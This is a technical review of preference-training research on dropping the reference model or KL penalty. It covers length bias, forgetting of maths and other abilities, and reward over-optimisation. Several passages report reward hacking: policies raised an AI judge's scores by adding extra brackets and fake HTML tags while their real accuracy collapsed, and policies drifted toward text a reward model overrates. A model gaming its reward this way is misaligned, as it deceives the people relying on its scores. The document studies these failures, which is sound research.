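With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27, and a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

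This allowed Park and colleagues to compare policies at the same average length. Policies trained with the penalty and a low beta wrote answers as long as those from ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogues and nearly 15% higher on summaries. They also had a higher KL divergence from the starting model, so a policy can move further from that model without writing longer answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes another loss, which changes how DPO computes the likelihood of a response and reportedly shortens answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

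Adding Park's length penalty to DPO introduces another hyperparameter to tune and makes the loss differ from the one under test. In Meng and colleagues' four settings, the penalty changed DPO's length-controlled win rate by between −0.6 and +2.3 points, leaving it 3.6 to 4.8 points below SimPO's.

For a reference ablation, the penalty would be more informative in the arm without a reference model. In an earlier example, a reference margin of −20 nats came entirely from the chosen response being 20 tokens longer. The bare loss with $\alpha = \beta$ gives the same logit as DPO for that pair, because the penalty replaces the part of the reference margin that comes from length. If this loss matched DPO on real data, the reference model would mainly be correcting for length. If it still fell short, the reference margin must contain something else useful, as Liu and colleagues' experiment with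 prompt-blind references already suggests.

Using several judges guards against the quirks of any one of them. Mahadik and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, judge the same chat answers from their nine DPO configurations. For policies with 1.7 billion parameters or more, the judges' rankings correlated at between 0.90 and 0.98. For the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers were too similar in quality to tell apart. Mahadik and colleagues point out that agreement between judges can't rule out biases they share. Feuer and colleagues found nearly the same link between style and overall score in all four of their judges, and averaging over judges would not remove a preference they all have.

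Human raters can serve as a check on AI judges, but they also tend to prefer long and well-formatted answers, so they need instructions about how to treat length. They are also expensive. With three raters per prompt, comparing two policies on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts takes 2,415 judgments, and comparing each of 20 tuning runs with a baseline takes 48,300. Liu and colleagues did not use human evaluation because they had so many runs to compare. It is cheaper to use AI judges during tuning and human raters only for the final comparison between the best policy trained with a reference model and the best one trained without.

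## Evaluations too narrow to show lost abilities

Even an unbiased judge scores only answers to the prompts in its benchmark. A main reason for keeping the policy near the reference model is to preserve the model's existing abilities, many of which are rarely needed in chat. Suppose 16 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts need arithmetic, and a policy that used to win half of these now loses them all. Its win rate drops by one percentage point, about as much as the noise in a single run. An experimenter who removes the reference model and tests only chat could therefore report no harm, or even a gain, for a policy that has lost its ability to do arithmetic.

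In both DPO and RLHF, the reference term applies only to the training prompts. If none of these asks for a proof or uses Vietnamese, the term doesn't directly penalise changes in how the model writes proofs or answers in Vietnamese. It can protect these abilities only indirectly, by limiting changes to the weights that produce all the model's answers.

### Maths scores after preference training

Meng and colleagues tested their models on six ability benchmarks and reported the results in an appendix. The largest changes were on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test. The table shows the change in points from each starting model, with the starting model's own score in the column heading. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. R-DPO is DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty. RRHF and SLiC-HF are earlier ranking losses.

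| Loss | Reference model | Supervised term | Mistral-Base (28.1) | Mistral-Instruct (40.5) | Llama-3-Base (46.3) | Llama-3-Instruct (68.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | −6.4 | −0.2 | −7.7 | −18.9 |
| IPO | Yes | No | −1.0 | −1.1 | −23.7 | −10.5 |
| KTO | Yes | No | +10.4 | −1.7 | −7.4 | −11.7 |
| R-DPO | Yes | No | −10.0 | −3.5 | −7.1 | −24.8 |
| SimPO | No | No | −5.9 | −5.2 | −14.8 | −18.0 |
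| RRHF | No | Yes | −23.4 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| SLiC-HF | No | Yes | +5.6 | −0.8 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| CPO | No | Yes | +4.9 | −1.8 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| ORPO | No | Yes | +14.0 | −3.6 | +3.7 | −4.1 |

SimPO and DPO lost about the same amount on GSM8K in two settings. In the other two, SimPO scored 5.1 points below DPO with Mistral-Instruct and 7.1 points below it with Llama-3-Base, although it led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.3 and 3.8 points respectively. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either gap. Differences between training runs might explain them, since each score comes from a single model.

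Some losses that use a reference model preserved maths ability and others did not, and the same is true of losses that don't use one. IPO and R-DPO both use a reference model, and each lowered the maths score by more than 20 points in one setting. SimPO, which doesn't use one, lowered the score by an average of 11.0 points over the four settings, within the range for the reference-based losses (2.6 for KTO to 11.3 for R-DPO). CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF also use no reference model, but never lowered the score by more than 4.1 points. Meng and colleagues credit ORPO's supervised term for preserving maths ability. RRHF also has a supervised term, but the Mistral-Base model trained with it solved only 4.8% of the problems.

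The Mistral-Base ORPO model appears to be one that ORPO's own developers released, so it may not have started from the same SFT model as the others, which would make its scores harder to compare. Models trained with a supervised term in the loss also tended to improve less on chat, so they may have kept their maths ability partly because training changed them less. But models with similar chat scores can still differ widely in maths. On Mistral-Base, KTO scored 13.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.5 on GSM8K, while DPO scored 15.1 and 21.8.

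### Other tests, and how an average hides a loss

The remaining five tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC), everyday situations (HellaSwag), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and ambiguous pronouns (Winograd). Each cell shows the change from the starting model, first for DPO and then for SimPO.

| Test | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
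| MMLU | −1.6 / −0.9 | +0.1 / +0.1 | −0.6 / −0.9 | −0.2 / −1.4 |
| ARC | +3.0 / +4.4 | +1.8 / +3.3 | +4.3 / +5.0 | +3.0 / +1.8 |
| HellaSwag | +2.8 / +2.8 | +1.1 / +1.2 | +2.5 / +1.7 | +2.2 / −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +12.7 / +10.3 | −0.1 / +1.6 | +8.2 / +14.1 | +7.4 / +9.0 |
| Winograd | +0.4 / +0.9 | +0.2 / −0.3 | +0.6 / +1.4 | +0.3 / −1.0 |
| Average, with GSM8K | +1.8 / +1.9 | +0.5 / +0.1 | +1.2 / +1.1 | −1.0 / −1.6 |

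Most scores rose, perhaps because the preference data contain similar prompts, as Meng and colleagues suggest. But the averages are misleading. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO's average rose by 1.1 points even though its GSM8K score fell by 14.8, because a gain of 14.1 on TruthfulQA offset most of that loss. An experimenter who published only the average would report that SimPO preserved the model's abilities, and did so as well as DPO.

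### What caused the drop in maths

Meng and colleagues offer several possible causes, including the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch between the chat templates (the markers that separate the speakers' turns) used in training and testing. They also point to loss functions that widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses without making the chosen one more probable. This could be especially harmful in maths, where the two solutions may differ by a single digit. If both become less probable, so do the correct steps they share.

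Users of the released Llama 3 models then reported worse results on maths and knowledge tests, so Meng and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with SimPO at several learning rates. They tested these models on ZeroEval, which gives the model no worked examples.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K, no examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
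| SimPO, learning rate $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The learning rate strongly affects both chat and maths scores. At $5\times10^{-7}$, the policy achieved two thirds of the largest chat gain and lost only 1.5 points on maths. Doubling the rate added 9.1 points on chat and lowered the maths score by another 19.6. A developer who chooses by chat score picks the highest rate, which Meng and colleagues used for their released model.

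The result also depends on how the test is run. The model in the last row loses 6.8 points on the ZeroEval version of MMLU, where it has to write its answer, but only 0.6 on the standard version, which shows five worked examples and compares the probabilities of the answer options. Some of the larger loss may come from answers in the wrong format, but a user would notice those too. Tests that only compare probabilities would not detect them, because a model that writes badly can still rank four options correctly.

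Google's Gemma 2 9B showed almost none of this decline. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4, while GSM8K went from 87.4 to 88.0 and MMLU from 72.7 to 72.2. DPO reached 67.8 on AlpacaEval 2, 88.5 on GSM8K and 72.2 on MMLU. Even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, SimPO left the maths score unchanged. Meng and colleagues attributed the contrast to an unidentified difference between the two models. A researcher who ran the ablation only on Gemma 2 would have concluded that neither loss harms maths.

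### Chat and ability tests choose different settings

Mahadik and colleagues give the clearest evidence that chat scores and ability tests favour different hyperparameters. They ran a grid of DPO configurations on five sizes of Qwen3. They call their seven ability tests static benchmarks, because these compare answers with fixed solutions. The seven include GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a test of following exact instructions. For each group of tests, the table gives the learning rate of the best configuration and the mean rank correlation between pairs of tests, which measures how well the tests agree on the ranking of configurations.

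| Model size (billions) | Best rate, chat | Best rate, static | Agreement, chat | Agreement, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $8\times10^{-6}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.7 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14 | $4\times10^{-7}$ | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.63 | −0.10 |

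At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for static tests is five times the best for chat, and at 8 and 14 billion it is ten times. Several of these values lie at the edge of the range tested, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

For these larger models, the higher learning rate gives a better average on the static tests, whereas in the SimPO runs on Llama 3 a higher rate improved chat and damaged maths. Meng and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation. The static average combines very different tests, so a higher rate could raise it if more training improves scores on misconceptions and science questions by more than it lowers maths scores. This is only a guess, and the starting models also differ, since Mahadik and colleagues trained their own SFT models from base models. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a lower learning rate always protects abilities.

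The low agreement among static tests doesn't mean that they are pure noise. Some pairs correlate strongly and others are strongly opposed, so a configuration that is good for one ability may be bad for another. This makes their average a weak instrument. If $n$ standardised scores have a mean correlation of $\bar\rho$, the standard deviation of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}{n}}.$$

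If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary correlations, this calculation gives 0.85 for the four chat tests and 0.24 for the seven static tests at 14 billion parameters. Large changes in single abilities mostly cancel out in the static average.

Adding a maths test at the end of a reference ablation therefore isn't enough if the hyperparameters were chosen by chat score. In the SimPO runs above, the run with the best chat score drops 21.1 points on GSM8K, while the best chat run among those that drop at most 2 points drops 1.5. The same reference-free objective can therefore look destructive or harmless, depending on how the run is chosen. Tuning each arm on chat may also leave DPO with cautious settings and its rival with aggressive ones, in which case the difference in maths reflects the settings. Plotting chat score against each ability for all the runs, and comparing the drops at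 equal chat scores, is more informative.

Mahadik and colleagues didn't test preference training without a reference model, so their results can't show whether removing it worsens the conflict between chat and other abilities.

### Forgetting at the same KL

Researchers often take a low KL as a sign that a policy has kept its abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues' small image experiment supports this, since KL predicted forgetting well there. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured the relation between KL and forgetting in larger language models for *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They first trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests safely, then fine-tuned these models on GSM8K without a KL penalty. They varied the learning rate and number of epochs, and ran the training with and without low-rank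 adapters.

As the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, safety and helpfulness scores both fell. Helpfulness dropped sharply in all models at about 0.3 nats per token, and larger models forgot less. These results come from ordinary fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to preference training, but they suggest that distance from the safety-trained model matters whether or not a reference term controls it.

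Distance is only part of the explanation, however. Sabbaghi and colleagues also developed FRPO, a reinforcement learning method meant to make a policy's behaviour survive later fine-tuning. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL could have, which leads to the objective

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

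together with the usual KL penalty towards the reference model. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to bad responses. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.5, and another earns 1 in 55% of its responses and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the objective is 0.50 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

Across 48 ways of fine-tuning Mistral, models first trained with FRPO kept more of their safety reward than models first trained with GRPO, a standard method, at similar KL values. In another experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths with each method until both scored 73.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, then fine-tuned both on code. The GRPO model's MATH500 score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO model's, at its best $\lambda$, fell to 64.5%, although their final coding scores were nearly equal. What a model forgets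 therefore depends on how it learned the ability as well as on later training.

Behaviour can also change a lot at a very low KL. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for dangerous instructions, and training lowers this to 50% without changing how it writes refusals or instructions. The KL on those prompts is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

per response. Over 200 tokens that is 0.004 nats per token, far below the 0.3 at which helpfulness collapsed. If such requests make up 1% of prompts, the average KL rises by less than 0.01 nats per response.

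### Whether the reference term protects abilities

A reference term could still be a better way to keep KL low than, say, a small learning rate, but the earlier example with two parameters shows that this isn't guaranteed. Both runs ended 5 nats from the start, the unpenalised one with both parameters at 1 and the penalised one with them at 3 and 1/3. If maths scores fall with the square of the first parameter, the penalised run's score falls nine times as far at the same KL. If they fall with the square of the second parameter instead, it falls a ninth as far. A penalty measured on chat prompts does little to limit changes that hardly affect chat, and those changes may still harm other abilities.

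In the 2022 InstructGPT experiments, RLHF lowered scores on several public language benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient, which strengthens the penalty for diverging from the reference model, lowered the reward without fully restoring scores on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into RLHF training worked better.

In FRPO, weakening the KL penalty helped, because the policy could move further and find behaviour that better survived later fine-tuning. But this result concerns behaviour learned during the RL stage, whereas a reference model is supposed to protect what the model learned earlier. Sabbaghi and colleagues kept a reference penalty in both methods, so they didn't test its removal. A direct test, which none of the experiments described here includes, would train one policy with a reference term and another without, bring both to the same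 KL and chat score, and then compare their other abilities.

### Losses that tests of correct answers miss

A policy can answer every test question correctly and still have lost something the test doesn't measure. Four such losses matter here, and matched comparisons of training with and without a reference model seem to be missing for all of them.

Output diversity is the best studied of the abilities that preference training can reduce. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made a model's outputs much less varied than SFT did, although the RLHF model performed better on unfamiliar inputs. Their RLHF runs included a KL penalty, so a reference term doesn't prevent the loss. A win rate based on one answer per prompt can't detect this loss, because a model that always writes the same good poem about autumn scores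 as well as one that writes a different, equally good poem each time.

The mathematics of DPO suggests why the reference model may do little here. If the reference model gives two styles of answer a probability of 50% each, and 60% of labellers prefer the first, the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With a beta of 0.1, the ideal policy then uses the first style 98% of the time. The maximum-entropy objective behind the bare reference-free loss gives the same 98% at that beta, because the reference model gives both styles equal probability. In both cases, only a higher beta would stop the policy from using the first style almost all the time.

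A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives the better of two options a 70% probability and training triples the log-odds, its confidence rises to 93% while its accuracy stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on MMLU questions after pretraining and much less so after post-training, but the report doesn't isolate the effect of the reference term. Meng and colleagues suspect that a large target margin in SimPO improves the ranking of responses but makes the model's probabilities less well calibrated, and they leave the question to later work.

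*Unintentional Unalignment* found that DPO can weaken a model's refusals even though its loss includes a reference model. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety or honesty and that UltraFeedback mainly rewards helpfulness. They find SimPO's high TruthfulQA scores promising, but that test covers misconceptions and is weak evidence of whether a model declines dangerous requests. A useful test of refusals also needs harmless prompts, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

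Languages absent from the preference data have received the least attention. Meng and colleagues and Mahadik and colleagues used only English ability tests. Running translated maths and knowledge questions before and after training would take little effort and would test the retention argument well, because English preference pairs don't directly train the policy to keep its abilities in other languages.

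### How much of the loss is permanent

Defenders of reference-free training can reply that most of the measured losses are small. In the standard tests, neither DPO nor SimPO lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU in any of the four main settings, most other scores rose, and Gemma 2 kept its maths ability. Larger losses were often avoidable with remedies that don't require a reference model. A lower learning rate preserved nearly all of Llama 3's maths ability, and adding a supervised term to SimPO restored much of it, though both lowered the chat score. Meng and colleagues also relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with a stronger reward model, which raised GSM8K from 49.8 to 54.5 for DPO and from 57.0 to 66.4 for KTO, and improved the chat scores of both.

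A low score may also reflect a changed habit, such as skipping intermediate steps, more than a lost skill. Worked examples in the prompt should help if the habit changed. The SimPO model that lost 21.1 points on GSM8K without examples lost 13.0 in the standard test, which provides five. The two tests differ in other ways, but most of the loss remained with examples. A brief round of fine-tuning on maths would be a stronger check. If the policy regained its old score after far fewer training examples than the original model needed to learn the skill, the ability was still largely there.

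## Why a result from one training setup does not carry over to another

Most of the ability tests above used models trained offline on preference pairs. Experimenters have also removed the reference model from online training, both with a learned reward model and with answers a program can check, as in mathematics. People often cite a result from one setup as evidence about another, although the reference model serves a different purpose in each.

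### What the reference does in each setup

| Setup | What the reference term changes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline preference pairs | The weight of each pair in the loss | Training concentrates on pairs the starting model ranks incorrectly, and answers grow longer |
| Online, learned reward model | The reward of every response the policy writes | The policy finds text that the reward model overrates |
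| Online, checkable answers | The reward of every response the policy writes | The policy loses abilities that the checker doesn't test |

Suppose a policy writes a meaningless string of brackets once in 10,000 samples. In offline training, the string appears in none of the preference pairs, so the loss never depends on it directly. In online training, the string eventually gets sampled. If the learned reward model rates it above every real answer, the update makes it more probable, so it appears more often in later samples and is reinforced again. If the reward instead comes from a program that checks the final answer, the string earns no reward and training makes it rarer.

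With a learned reward, the KL penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately. With a reliable checker, the penalty is no longer needed for this purpose, and the remaining reasons to use it are to preserve other abilities and keep training stable.

### Summarisation with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün ran the most direct test of the learned-reward setup. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares the reward of each sampled response with the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. One arm used the usual KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. The other dropped the reference model and used an entropy bonus instead, with six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o mini compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

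| Model | Learning rate | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | $10^{-6}$ | Stable | Over-optimised |
| 1B | $10^{-7}$ | – | Stable, better than the SFT model |
| 2.8B | $10^{-6}$ | Stable | Over-optimised |
| 2.8B | $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | – | Over-optimised at all six coefficients |
| 6.9B | $10^{-6}$ | Stable, with a low KL | Over-optimised |
| 6.9B | $10^{-7}$ | – | Stable |

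Where training with the bonus was stable, the small learning rate was enough to explain it, since the 1B model did about as well at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ with the bonus coefficient set to zero. The 2.8B model needed more than a small learning rate. Even at $5\times10^{-8}$, a twentieth of the rate at which the KL penalty worked, every run over-optimised and none beat the SFT model.

Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by a restoring force. Both arms add a term to the reward of each sampled response:

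$$-\beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. Suppose the policy has drifted into writing strange 50-token summaries. It gives their tokens an average log-probability of −2, while the reference model gives them −6. With a beta of 0.05, the KL term subtracts 10 from the reward, and it would subtract more if the policy drifted further. The entropy term adds 0.1. Before the drift, with an average of −1, it added 0.05, so the bonus has grown slightly as the text got worse. An entropy bonus does discourage a policy from repeating one string, but varied nonsense earns more of it than good prose does.

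The entropy bonus rose in the over-optimised runs and fell in the stable ones. To check whether over-optimisation came from a general weakness in their setup, Çağatan and Akgün flipped the sign of the entropy term, so that the policy was rewarded more for responses to which it already assigned high probability. At $10^{-6}$, where the 1B model had over-optimised with the bonus, it trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL penalty's. Coefficients of 0.2 and above stalled learning. No coefficient gave a stable improvement at 2.8 billion parameters.

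The paper takes the 1B result as a sign that the entropy bonus itself contributes to the instability. But the smallest flipped coefficient, 0.01, is close to having no entropy term, and it still left the 1B model too unconstrained. Training at this rate therefore seems to fail even without an entropy bonus. A simpler reading is that the policy needs a constraint, which the flipped term provides at one model size and the bonus does not provide at any size.

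The 2.8B results also suggest that single runs are noisy. The model over-optimised with a bonus of 0.01, while the learned reward stopped improving with a flipped term of 0.01. If the average log-probability per token is about −1, the two runs differ by 0.02 in a reward that Çağatan and Akgün scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. Such a small change should hardly matter, so chance may explain part of the difference in outcomes.

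### Unequal arms and a small contrast

Çağatan and Akgün write that their two arms differ only in whether the added term refers to an external policy. But the terms also differ in strength, because the entropy term is divided by length and the KL term is not. For a 50-token summary, the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, gives each nat a weight of 0.01, a fifth of the KL penalty's 0.05. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a KL penalty with almost no penalty than to comparing two regularisers of equal strength. A stronger entropy term might not have helped, since it pulls the policy towards uniformly random text, but a matched comparison would need the same normalisation in both arms.

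Each configuration had one training seed, and all of them used the same task and model family. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that they can't fully rule out ordinary variation between runs as the reason training failed at 2.8B when both a smaller and a larger model could train stably. The six failures at 2.8B are also weaker evidence than they look if, as seems likely, all six runs used the same reward model, because a single flaw in it could ruin them all. But the KL run at 2.8B stayed stable, as one would hope from a penalty that protects against flaws in the reward.

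The paper's main conclusion is that removing the reference works offline, in SimPO, and fails online. Results in an appendix weaken this contrast. Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with SimPO on the same summarisation task. At $10^{-6}$, a learning rate that works for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every target margin from 0 to 2, and more so at larger margins. At $2\times10^{-7}$, it did well. So for the 1B model, training without a reference failed at $10^{-6}$ and worked at a rate five to ten times lower, both offline and online. The clearest difference between the setups comes from the 2.8B model, which they did not train with SimPO.

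SimPO tolerates higher learning rates on chat data, possibly because the models are stronger and the task is harder. If so, an offline result may not carry over even to another offline dataset.

### Strength and location

Removing the KL penalty removes both the constraint on the policy and the reference model that the constraint keeps it close to. An experimenter can instead keep the penalty and change the reference model by periodically replacing it with a copy of the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared these reference resets with a lower beta.

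In theory the two should be equivalent. If training reaches the ideal policy before each reset, the policy after stage $k$ is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference model. This is the ideal policy for a fixed reference and a beta of $\beta/k$. In the earlier example with an 80:20 split between responses A and B, a beta of 1 brings B to 40% in the first stage. After a reset, B ends the second at 65%, exactly where a single stage with a beta of 0.5 would have put it.

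If only the strength of the pull toward the reference model mattered, lowering beta would work as well as resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries, using a large reward model in place of human judgment, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained with a variant of GRPO, which, like RLOO, compares samples for the same prompt, and reset the reference every 200 steps. For Pythia 1B, no value of beta with a fixed reference matched the resets. A run with resets and a beta of 0.3 reached roughly the same learned reward as a run with a fixed reference and a beta of 0.06, as the formula predicts, but the large reward model scored it clearly higher.

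A second control kept the original reference and lowered beta to $\beta/k$ in stage $k$. The ideal policy at every stage is then the same as with resets, and only the location of the reference differs. This schedule did better than a constant beta but worse than resets, so the choice of reference matters separately from the strength of the pull towards it. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a strong pull towards the latest policy keeps training inside a region where the reward model has turned out to be accurate, while a weak pull towards the original model lets the policy leave that region.

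They trace this to sharp peaks in the reward. They argue that when a response gets a much higher reward than very similar responses, the difference is probably due to an error. During each stage, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy settled in a flatter region, and the reward model made smaller errors on the policy's own output. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text doesn't have, so the support for this explanation is mostly experimental.

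Resets are also one of the few changes to the reference that researchers have tested in both online and offline training. The table gives win rates against the dataset's summaries.

| Model | SFT model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.6 |
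| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 73.4 |

Resetting the reference model added 8 to 16 points for three of the four models in online training, but changed the score by less than 2 points in either direction in offline training. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO gains nothing because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks for the policy to climb. Another possible reason, based on the formulas, is that resetting the reference in DPO makes each pair's reference margin equal to its current policy margin, which returns every logit to zero and every weight to 0.50. Training then resumes on pairs it had already finished with, and no new responses enter the data.

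### Instructions instead of summaries

The advantage of resets did not carry over to a second online task. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences. They searched for the best strength of each regulariser and stopped each run early. One arm used no reference but penalised the size of the reward's gradient, which directly steers the policy away from sharp peaks. To apply this penalty, the algorithm takes a small trial step along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to correct the update.

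| Model size | SFT model | No regulariser | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient penalty, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Without a regulariser, the win rate was 4 to 9 points lower than with the KL penalty. Early stopping did not make up for the missing penalty, although it worked about as well as the penalty in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. But the best arm at every size had no reference model. Training against a learned reward therefore seems to need some protection from the reward's errors, and a reference model is one way to provide it.

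The 1.5B result depends on the whole pipeline. Ackermann and colleagues ran it three times, each time repeating SFT, preference data collection, reward model training and the search for the best settings. The final win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a KL penalty, and 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% with resets, so resets did worse in two runs and better in one. Most experiments that remove the reference model use one SFT model and one reward model, and varying only the seed of the last stage would not reveal this variation.

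### The same questions with two kinds of reward

The cleanest evidence that the type of reward matters comes from another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two rewards for correctness. In one arm, a program compared the final answer with the true one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the policy's response from 1 to 5, given the question and the true answer. The table shows true accuracy on held-out questions.

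| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Effect of removing the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | +7.9 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | +0.5 |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | −3.5 |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | −53.6 |

When the program supplied the reward, removing the KL penalty was harmless or helpful. When the judge supplied it, removing the penalty destroyed the larger model's maths ability while the judge's scores kept rising. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies trained without regularisation earned high scores by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. This happened even though the judge was given the true answer, which a reward model for chat never has.

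The smaller effects are less certain. The 0.5B figures are averages over three seeds, and the 3.5-point loss is within the spread across those seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also kept beta at 0.05, the value from the chat experiments, so a smaller beta might have recovered the 7.9 points apparently lost to the penalty. Neither seed variation nor the choice of beta could explain the 53.6-point gap, though that gap comes from one run per arm.

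### Reasoning recipes without the penalty

Developers of reasoning models have acted on results of the first kind. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the KL penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability. Each team made this choice as part of a much larger training recipe, so these examples don't isolate the penalty's effect.

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the penalty by training Qwen3 1.7B on maths using GRPO, with and without the penalty, for three reward designs. The first rewards only correct answers. The second, O1, also rewards short ones. The third adds the self-aligned reward, which is high when the response is much more probable given the question than on its own, and tends to favour concise answers. The table shows averages over five maths benchmarks.

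| Reward | Accuracy with KL penalty | Accuracy without | Length with KL penalty | Length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4 | 54.0 | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and O1 | 52.6 | 52.8 | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned | 54.1 | 53.3 | 602 | 560 |

Average accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points, and accuracy on any single benchmark by at most 2.1. Han and colleagues conclude that training stayed stable and that the model did not diverge far from the base model. If so, the experiment was a weak test of the penalty.

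The direction of the small changes is still suggestive, but only weakly, because each arm had one run and there are no error estimates. Removing the penalty made answers shorter and less accurate with the self-aligned reward, but longer and slightly more accurate with the other two rewards. Han and colleagues interpret this as each run moving further towards whichever part of its reward dominates. The self-aligned part doesn't depend on correctness, so it is the part a policy could most easily increase at the expense of accuracy.

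Results like these can't show whether RLHF needs a reference model. Removing the penalty lets the policy move further towards a high reward, which helps if the reward is right and does harm if it is wrong. An experiment whose checker is nearly always right measures the benefit and almost none of the harm. The harm in RLHF depends on errors that the maths reward doesn't contain, so even a thousand successful maths runs would not put an upper limit on it. Han and colleagues' comparison also covered only maths, so it doesn't show whether the penalty protected other abilities.

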